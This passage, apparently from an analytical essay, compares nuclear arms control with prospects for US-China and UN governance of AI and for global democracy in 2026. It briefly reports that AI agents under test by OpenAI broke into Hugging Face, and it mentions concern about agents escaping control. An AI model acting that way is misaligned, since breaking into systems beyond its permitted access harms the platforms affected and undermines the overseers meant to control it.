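Like making bomb material, training a frontier AI system requires a scarce input and a large site, and a few organisations do nearly all of it. It also raises the problem the consultants found with uranium plants, because the same data centre can train a medical system or a dangerous one. A treaty would therefore probably have to limit the amount of training, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, instead of asking inspectors to judge the developer's purpose.

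The United States has a large lead over China in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it suggests that the United States would again be the side giving up an advantage. An agreement would still need to include China, because a centre with the power of 50,000 H100 chips could pass the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. On the same assumptions, a cluster of sixteen would take five years.

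Deudney's mutual monitoring could work for data centres. China and the United States could inspect each other's sites, and either could resume training if the other broke the agreement. Neither would need to hand its chips to a world authority, but both would still depend on the countries that supply the chips.

A finished model is a different problem, because anyone who has the file can copy it. The best freely downloadable models now trail the leading ones by only some months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made it downloadable on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that by 3 December it led the downloadable models in one independent ranking. No government can recall the copies. Groves wanted at least five years to move control of the bomb through its stages. If an AI treaty took that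 long, the models it started with would be public long before its last stage.

Limits on chips do less to stop people from running a copy of an existing model than from training a new one. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the model. The draft treaty doesn't require a cluster of that size to be registered, and it could run a stolen or downloaded model straight away.

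Pathogens lack even the bottleneck that AI has in training. In August 1946, one of Baruch's deputies told a meeting that there was no known means of effective control over biological warfare and that the Americans could propose only "a mere convention". Governments agreed to a convention in 1972, and it still has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

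Two powers would not be enough. Suppose each of the world's 193 countries has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being the source of a catastrophic release. The chance of at least one release is then 17.6 per cent a year. If the United States and China made their own laboratories perfectly safe, it would fall only to 17.4 per cent. Those two countries have far more than their share of advanced laboratories, but even if they accounted for a third of the risk, two-thirds would remain. The rest of the world would also have to license laboratories and screen orders for DNA, which takes police and regulators in nearly every country and would gain little from a world army.

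Two powers could control the training of the most advanced AI for as long as they and their allies control the supply of chips. The United States and Russia could remove most of the world's nuclear weapons on their own, since they have nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. Eliminating them all would require the cooperation of all nine nuclear-armed states and inspections in every country able to make bomb material. Controlling engineered pathogens, or AI models that anyone can already download, would require the cooperation of nearly every state.

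## Whether the great powers could form and keep such an arrangement

To rule jointly over a dangerous technology, the great powers would have to take four steps. They would need to agree on the danger, limit their own behaviour, check that each was keeping to those limits, and jointly enforce rules on everyone else. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had partly taken all four steps for nuclear weapons, even though they still aimed thousands of warheads at each other. The United States and China began a new round of talks on AI in 2026, but so far they have done little more than agree that there are dangers to discuss.

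### How two rivals wrote one treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the clearest case of rivals writing rules for everyone else. In the early 1960s the main obstacle to a treaty was West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several member countries, partly so that West Germany would not want a bomb of its own. Soviet leaders refused any treaty that allowed the fleet, because they feared it would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons.

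China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the spread of the bomb look like a more urgent problem. President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, and in January 1965 it recommended a much greater effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 Johnson had abandoned the fleet plan. The Soviet government accepted wording that let American bombs stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them.

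In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not settled who would inspect Western Europe. Countries without the bomb then won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and a term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it took effect in 1970.

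The final text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still favoured the countries that drafted it. Only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty requires inspections only in other members. Any of the five that has joined can block an amendment. China and France did not join until 1992.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, including their own allies. Others often describe it as a bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament.

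Suppose, with invented figures, that a superpower gains 1 point by arming an ally, and its rival loses 3. If both arm an ally, each loses 2, and if neither does, each stays at 0. States A and B faced the same dilemma, but the superpowers can escape it more easily. An ally needs years and large plants to make a bomb, so the rival has time to notice and threaten to arm an ally of its own. A superpower also has its own reasons to hold back, since an ally with the bomb needs less protection and is harder to control.

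### Making allies comply

Each superpower mostly policed its own side, where it had the most influence. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and warned that going ahead would endanger the whole security relationship. South Korea, which relied on tens of thousands of American troops, gave up the plant. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, and American officials then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied it with plutonium.

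In 1959 the Soviet Union went back on a promise to give China a sample bomb. It also made its Eastern European allies return used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium. In 1985 it got North Korea to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by offering it nuclear power stations.

The rivals sometimes worked together directly. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the site, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it called off the test. It still built six bombs, and dismantled them only around 1990.

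The United States and the Soviet Union never managed to act together against a country as strong as China. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe one attempt in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Six years later a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and the United States opposed one.

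Rivalry could also make a superpower stop enforcing the rules on a smaller country. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its uranium enrichment. That December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. Aid resumed in the early 1980s, and Pakistan was able to build a bomb by the end of the decade. Something similar could happen with AI if the United States or China wanted a third state's help against the other more than it wanted that state to obey the rules.

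### What the treaty did and did not achieve

In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains at most part of the difference, because many countries never wanted a bomb and others preferred American protection. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that the treaty worked, since both had started work on nuclear weapons and stopped under pressure. But that pressure came from the United States, an ally they depended on, which might have applied it without a treaty.

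The treaty did not limit how many weapons the superpowers could have. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature, and the total kept rising until 1986. Its inspections also missed violations. Iraq was a member, but inspectors learned how far its secret weapons programme had gone only after the Gulf War of 1991.

The superpowers therefore imposed limits on others before they accepted any on their own missiles. That sequence would be much less useful for AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which would be making the rules. A treaty that bound everyone except American and Chinese companies would leave the most powerful systems unrestricted. It might still help with a narrower problem, such as keeping hacking tools or instructions for making pathogens away from terrorists.

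### The end of limits on American and Russian weapons

The superpowers first agreed to limit their own long-range missiles in 1972, and several more agreements followed. The last was New START, signed in 2010, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

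New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). President Trump wants a new agreement that would also limit China's arsenal. He raised the idea with President Xi Jinping in May and described the response as very positive, although China had previously been unenthusiastic about such a pact.

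No single limit on nuclear warheads looks fair to the United States, Russia and China alike. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, while the Pentagon puts China's arsenal at more than 600. If all three accepted a cap of 1,000, the United States and Russia would each have to scrap more than 4,000 warheads, while China could add almost 400. If all three froze their arsenals instead, China would have to accept about an eighth of what each rival had.

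A week after Trump left Beijing, Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. GDN Online reported that in a joint statement they criticised Trump's planned "Golden Dome" missile defence and called American nuclear policy "irresponsible". Missile defence matters most to the country with the fewest missiles, so China is unlikely to accept a low cap on its missiles while the United States builds the system.

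The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members made permanent in 1995, has lasted much longer than any of the limits the superpowers placed on themselves. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and New START has also ended. Great powers seem to find it easier to keep agreements that limit others than agreements that limit themselves. Even an agreement with a 98 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

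### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the talks by then, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed them in interviews.

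The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the first session under that arrangement took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but they did not hold a second session while he was in office.

Bessent told CNBC that he and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had agreed on regular talks and an emergency line for AI accidents. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, he hoped they would come to share a view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups. In July, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for this and said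 the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

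The two governments described the AI agreement in slightly different terms, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue and puts the exchange in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to be careful with agreements that only one side has described.

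Neither text limits what either country may build. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent set out what he wanted from the next meeting, in Shenzhen, China. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

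Meanwhile, both governments were competing as hard as before. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The same day, when a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

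Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives only his account. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more, but it would be very hard to check, because the other side can't tell from a missile whether a person or a program chose its target.

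It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place in November. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, had a caption that still described the session as due that month. Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the session did take place, neither government has made public any limits it produced.

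Trump and Xi also held a three-way meeting with Putin on 19 November, the first of its kind. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points:

- **The UN.** The three countries committed themselves to reforming it, without saying how.
- **Oil.** They plan to increase supplies of refined petroleum products.
- **International courts.** They hold that the International Criminal Court must respect the immunity of state officials and must not abuse its jurisdiction.
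- **Nuclear weapons.** They will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration contains no limit on warheads and does not mention AI. It also does not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). The three leaders asked for restraint from the International Criminal Court, which none of their countries has joined and which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a London think tank, called this request the most interesting part of the meeting.

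The pledge on the UN also shows the limits of what three powers can do without the others. Britain and France took no part in the negotiations, and either could still block a change to the Charter.

### How far the talks have come

| Step | United States and Soviet Union on nuclear weapons | United States and China on AI, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the danger | Strong after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's test of 1964 | Agreement to discuss risks, but no common list of them |
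| Mutual restraint | Limits on long-range missiles from 1972 | No limits on development; a reported understanding about military decisions |
| Verification | Satellites from 1972, regular inspections from 1988 | None |
| Joint enforcement on others | Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1970, applied unevenly | None |

The record on joint enforcement is slightly better for nuclear weapons. In September Trump and Xi agreed that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop them, and in November Putin joined them in a promise to hold talks on proliferation. But they did not agree on what to do about a country that broke the rules. With AI, the great powers are still using their strongest tools against each other. The United States uses chip controls to hold back China, which would have to be a partner in any joint arrangement.

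Verification may be the hardest step. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. For example, an inspector who counts missiles at a base also learns where they are, which would help a rival attack them. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in Iraq after 1991.

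The same trade-off probably applies to AI, although Coe and Vaynman were writing about conventional and nuclear arms. An inspector who can confirm what a company is training might also learn how its best models work, or find a weak point that a saboteur could use. Chips that reported only how much computing they had done would reveal less, but both governments would have to trust the chips. Satellites made the 1972 limits possible because each side could count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what is being trained there.

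### Talks without limits, or the start of something larger

Sceptics can point out that three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 produced no limits on AI development. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly found that the Beijing summit led to few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that sees its lead as its main protection has little reason to agree to a limit that would let its rival catch up.

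The talks are also easy to break off. Because they began inside the trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could stop them, and the tariff truce was still unsettled when Trump left Shenzhen. Calls on an emergency line could also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

One reason for hope is that nuclear arms control also began with ways to communicate. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In 1971 each promised to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, which is close to what the AI incident channel is meant to do. The first limits on long-range missiles followed eight months later.

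The hotline agreement was much more specific than anything the two governments have published about the AI channel. It set out the cable's route, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the equipment at each end. A comparable AI agreement would define what counts as an incident and name the offices that had to report one. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good test of that definition, because it happened on American companies' systems, but an agent that can break into one platform may be able to break into others abroad.

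Fudan University (2026) gave an optimistic Chinese view of the Beijing meeting, crediting it with moving AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has described "safety in parallel", a modest goal that fits such talks. Each country would make its own systems safer and learn from the other's work, without waiting for a binding treaty.

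Sharing safety methods could work where a precaution is nearly worth taking anyway. Suppose a safety test would save an American developer 2 units in avoided accidents but take 3 units of time and effort. The developer will skip it. If a Chinese laboratory shares a method that reduces the time and effort to 1, the developer has reason to run the test whether or not anyone in China does the same. But an easier method would not be enough if the test delayed a release so long that the developer lost 10 by falling behind. Sharing methods can therefore reduce accidents, but it can't stop a race in which developers lose by being cautious.

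The Cold War also suggests that the great powers could be slow to get from talking to agreeing on limits. Almost nine years passed between the hotline agreement and the first limits on long-range missiles. At the same pace, an AI channel agreed in September 2026 would lead to the first limits on AI in the summer of 2035.

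## Whether global democracy could come about

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI, but no government is negotiating to create a world parliament, and many political scientists think such a parliament could never work. The American scholar Robert Keohane, for example, has called global democracy "infeasible". Koenig-Archibugi (2011) examined the sceptics' reasons in *Is global democracy possible?* and concluded that global democracy is unlikely but not impossible.

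### Does democracy have preconditions?

Sceptics often argue that democracy needs certain conditions, such as a shared culture, and that the world as a whole does not meet them. Koenig-Archibugi asks whether each condition is necessary or only helpful. If even one country became a democracy without meeting a condition, that condition is not necessary, and its absence cannot prove that global democracy is impossible.

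| Supposed requirement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Cultural unity | Across 166 countries, ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions had no significant effect on democracy |
| Wealth | Between 1950 and 1990, countries became democracies at almost every level of income, though richer democracies lasted longer |
| Economic equality | Brazil and South Africa were democracies with nearly as much inequality as the whole world |
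| Small size | Among more than 200 countries from 1960 to 2000, larger ones did better on several measures of democracy |
| A state with a monopoly of force | Most accounts call the northern United States a democracy before the Civil War, when the federal government had no such monopoly |

The last case is weaker than it looks, because those accounts overlook the exclusion of women and most black men from voting.

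Koenig-Archibugi cites India as evidence that a democracy can manage without several of these conditions at once, not just without any one of them. When he wrote, India had nearly 1.2 billion people, and its census had recorded 114 languages. In 2004 almost 40 per cent of its adults were illiterate.

But at independence in 1947 India inherited an army, courts and a civil service from British rule, and the world has no such inheritance. Koenig-Archibugi himself finds that one condition does seem necessary, namely enough central power to carry out decisions and protect people's right to take part. He thinks this can fall short of a monopoly of force, but it is still much more than any global body has now. India is therefore good evidence that a huge, poor and divided population can govern itself once it has a state, but it provides little evidence about whether such a population could create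 one by agreement.

India has also become a less secure example. Since 2017, the V-Dem Institute has classed it as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough to make it a democracy.

Several missing conditions can also make an outcome very unlikely even if none of them is necessary. Suppose that a typical country has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a democracy, and that each of five missing conditions halves that chance. A country that lacks all five then has a chance of about 1.6 per cent. A few such countries would still become democracies, which would show that none of the five conditions was necessary. Koenig-Archibugi accepts this, and says his argument is compatible with global democracy being "a very unlikely event".

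He then asks whether a world body with enough power could form at all. Realists, who see world politics as a struggle for power and security among states, think that states merge only when one conquers another or when several unite against a common enemy. Conquering the whole world would produce an empire, and a worldwide union would have no outside enemy to unite against.

Koenig-Archibugi replies with two cases in which the distribution of authority changed for other reasons. The first is the end of the European empires. About a third of the world's people lived under colonial rule in 1939, and forty years later very few did. Of 121 countries that became independent between 1816 and 1980, only 23 fought the colonial power's forces to do so. In many of the others, colonial rule ended partly because people had stopped regarding it as legitimate. This shows that ideas can transform world politics,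 but the end of empire also made global democracy harder to reach, since it created dozens of new states that value their independence. The second case, the European Parliament, is a better precedent because governments gave power to a body above them.

### How Europe's assembly became a parliament

In 1952 six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a High Authority that could make binding decisions and impose fines on companies. National parliaments sent 78 of their own members to an assembly that supervised the Authority. Later treaties turned that assembly into a lawmaking body.

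| Year | What the assembly gained |
|---|---|
| 1952 | The right to question the High Authority and, by a two-thirds vote, dismiss it |
| 1970 and 1975 | Control over part of the budget, then the right to reject all of it |
| 1979 | Direct election by voters in nine countries |
| 1987 | The right to reject some laws, which governments could then pass only unanimously |
| 1993 | The right to block laws outright in some areas |
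| 2009 | An equal say with governments over most laws |

Governments granted these powers even though they could not control how the Parliament would use them. Koenig-Archibugi, drawing on research by the political scientist Berthold Rittberger, argues that they did so mainly because they were worried about legitimacy. Each time governments moved decisions to the European level, national parliaments lost some control over them, and a stronger European Parliament helped make up for this loss. Efficiency is a poor explanation, because involving the Parliament sometimes made decisions harder to reach.

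The Parliament also made good use of small powers. In 1980 the European Court of Justice struck down a regulation on a sweetener because governments had adopted it without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. The opinion was only advisory, but the ruling meant that the Parliament could delay a law by withholding it.

This history is strong evidence that governments can share power with an elected body without being conquered first, but several of the conditions that helped are missing at the world level. The High Authority had binding powers from the start, so its members' parliaments had a reason to want control over it. All six founders were democracies, whereas China has no freely elected parliament that would complain about losing power to a global body. The founders were also neighbours with similar economies, and they shared American protection against the Soviet Union. Koenig-Archibugi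 thinks the Soviet threat may have encouraged the early steps. National judges came to apply European law against their own governments, which would be dangerous for a judge in an authoritarian state.

The European Parliament also took 41 years to gain the power to block a law. As its powers grew, turnout fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2014, before recovering to about 51 per cent in 2024. Dahl's worry about remote institutions applies even to this parliament, the most successful above the level of the state.

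### What people tell pollsters

Governments might move faster if their citizens wanted them to. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports surveys of almost 42,000 people, conducted between 2018 and 2021 in 17 countries that have 54 per cent of the world's population. The national samples ranged from about 1,000 people in Spain to about 3,600 in France.

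Each person rated one randomly chosen version of a proposal for a world government, on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The first version gave no details. The second, democratic version gave everyone in the world a say through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". The third limited the world government to global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, and left everything else to national governments. The fourth combined the second and third. In 2021, the researchers added versions that used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue.

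| Version of the world government | Support if every country counts equally | Support weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to global issues, with the pandemic as the example | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited, with the pandemic as the example | 72% | 74% |

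Either description alone raised support by almost 20 points when countries were weighted equally, but combining them added little more. People seem to fear a world government mainly when they have to imagine for themselves what it would be like.

Only the ten countries surveyed in 2021 saw the version in the last row, and they did not include the United States or Russia, where support was lowest. In those ten countries, the democratic version with the broader list of issues averaged about 74 per cent, so the 72 per cent in the last row does not show that a pandemic makes people keener on world government. None of the versions mentioned AI or nuclear weapons, so we can only infer how people would feel about a world government that controlled either.

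Support for the combined version ranged from 45 per cent in the United States to 82 per cent in Egypt, with 56 per cent in Russia and about 71 per cent in China. The American result is less precise than the others because the 1,063 respondents were spread over four versions and nearly a third gave no answer. That leaves fewer than 200 answers for each version and a margin of error of about 7 points. Still, American majorities opposed all four versions.

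In general, Ghassim and Pauli found more support in countries that were populous, poor, less free or less powerful. This is a problem for supporters of global democracy, because they most need the agreement of the most powerful countries.

A second survey asked about reforming the UN instead of creating a new government. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) asked respondents to choose between imaginary versions of the UN. The respondents lived in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to Ghassim's article for Democracy Without Borders. The versions differed in features such as veto rights, how votes were divided between countries and how decisions were enforced, according to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*. By comparing many of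 these choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

They found wide support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. But people's preferences also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. Agreement on a more democratic UN could therefore break down once negotiators started dividing up the seats.

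### Why support may not become pressure

Much of the support for a world government is mild. Of the 69 per cent who backed the combined version, 28 points came from people who "somewhat" supported it and 17 from strong supporters. In China only 6 per cent supported it strongly. In the United States, strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by two to one.

A minority can outweigh a majority if it cares more about the issue. Suppose that 690 of 1,000 voters favour a world parliament and 310 oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 8 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the parliament gains about 14 votes and loses about 25.

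Most people in the same 17 countries also do not see global governance as highly undemocratic, according to surveys reported in Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*. People can like the idea of a world parliament without feeling that its absence is worth campaigning about.

People are also unlikely to campaign for something they think will never happen. Ghassim's doctoral thesis, *Who on earth wants global democracy*, treats beliefs about feasibility as one factor shaping people's attitudes and actions. Koenig-Archibugi makes the related point that global democracy may be possible only if enough people believe it is.

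The support may still be sincere. In *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), Fabre and colleagues tested this in the United States and four western European countries, using a global climate policy that would cost those countries money. They found no sign that people exaggerated their support to look good, and six in ten preferred a political programme that included the policy. This makes it less likely that people are just giving pollsters agreeable answers, although a climate payment is a much smaller step than a world government.

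Even if support is sincere, citizens need some way to influence their government. Egyptian respondents were the most supportive, but Egypt is an autocracy, and its citizens have few safe ways to make political demands.

### Seats for countries without free elections

The European Community admitted only democracies. Franco's Spain sought closer ties in 1962, but Spain did not join until 1986, after it had returned to free elections. A world assembly with the same rule would exclude most of the world's people. V-Dem counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, and 72 per cent of people lived in the autocracies.

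If a 1,000-member assembly allotted seats to countries by population, about 720 members would come from autocracies. If India, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy, is counted as a democracy instead, the number falls to about 540, still a majority. Not all of these members would take orders from a ruler, since opposition parties can win some seats in many autocracies.

An assembly of democracies alone would be more democratic but would control less of the technology. According to a UN report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. If the rules kept China out and the United States refused to join, the members would have at most about 10 per cent.

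Strict entry rules also do not keep members democratic. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary was no longer a full democracy, but Hungary kept its seats and its vote.

Choosing members by lottery would avoid the need for national elections. In 2021 a group of organisations held a Global Assembly on the climate crisis, with 100 members chosen by lot to reflect the world's population. The members met online and agreed on a declaration, which the organisers presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that ordinary people from very different countries can agree on a common text, but the governments in Glasgow had no duty to act on the declaration. A lottery would also not protect a member who opposed an authoritarian government at home.

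### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has 40 experts serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. It publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year. Neither body may deal with military AI, and neither can make binding rules or inspect a laboratory.

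The United States under President Trump opposed even this. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

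The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act. But according to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the panel's scientific work.

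The first full Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was building countries' capacity to use and develop AI, while most other groups put safety first. A universal body might therefore spend less time on catastrophic risk than its supporters hope.

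The United States sent an official to the Dialogue but opposes any move from discussion to common rules. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). A State Department official said in June that the government still saw some benefit in working with partners on particular security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). When the Security Council discussed advanced AI in September, Kratsios warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes China as taking the opposite position at that meeting.

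China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, with all countries taking part as equals, according to a statement by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China has given up little by taking this position so far, because neither UN body can restrict a Chinese company. China is also setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

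China defends equality between governments. If every government had one vote on AI, Chinese citizens still could not freely choose who cast China's vote. Koenig-Archibugi sets out seven features that a global democracy needs, and the first is the only one that the UN's new bodies clearly have.

| Feature | UN panel and Dialogue | European Union, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every region of the world | Yes | No, only 27 European countries |
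| Makes binding decisions on global issues | No | Yes, on agreed subjects for its members |
| Its members answer to citizens | Only indirectly, through governments that voters can remove | Mostly |
| Represents citizens equally | No | Partly, since small countries get extra seats |
| Gives no veto to small minorities | Does not arise, since it makes no binding decisions | Partly, since one government can block decisions on tax and foreign policy |
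| Has independent courts | No | Yes |
| Can secure compliance | No | Yes, through courts and fines |

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are supposed to find "common understandings" on what international AI governance should cover first. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country makes the process more legitimate but substantial agreement harder. No Dialogue after the May meeting is certain. In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies.

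## Whether a crisis would produce either arrangement

Governments show little sign of creating either arrangement in ordinary times, so supporters of each tend to count on a crisis to bring it about. Tännsjö's imagined climate disaster is the most explicit example. In AI policy, Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that some security experts have long thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American reactor accident of 1979.

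### How a shock could help

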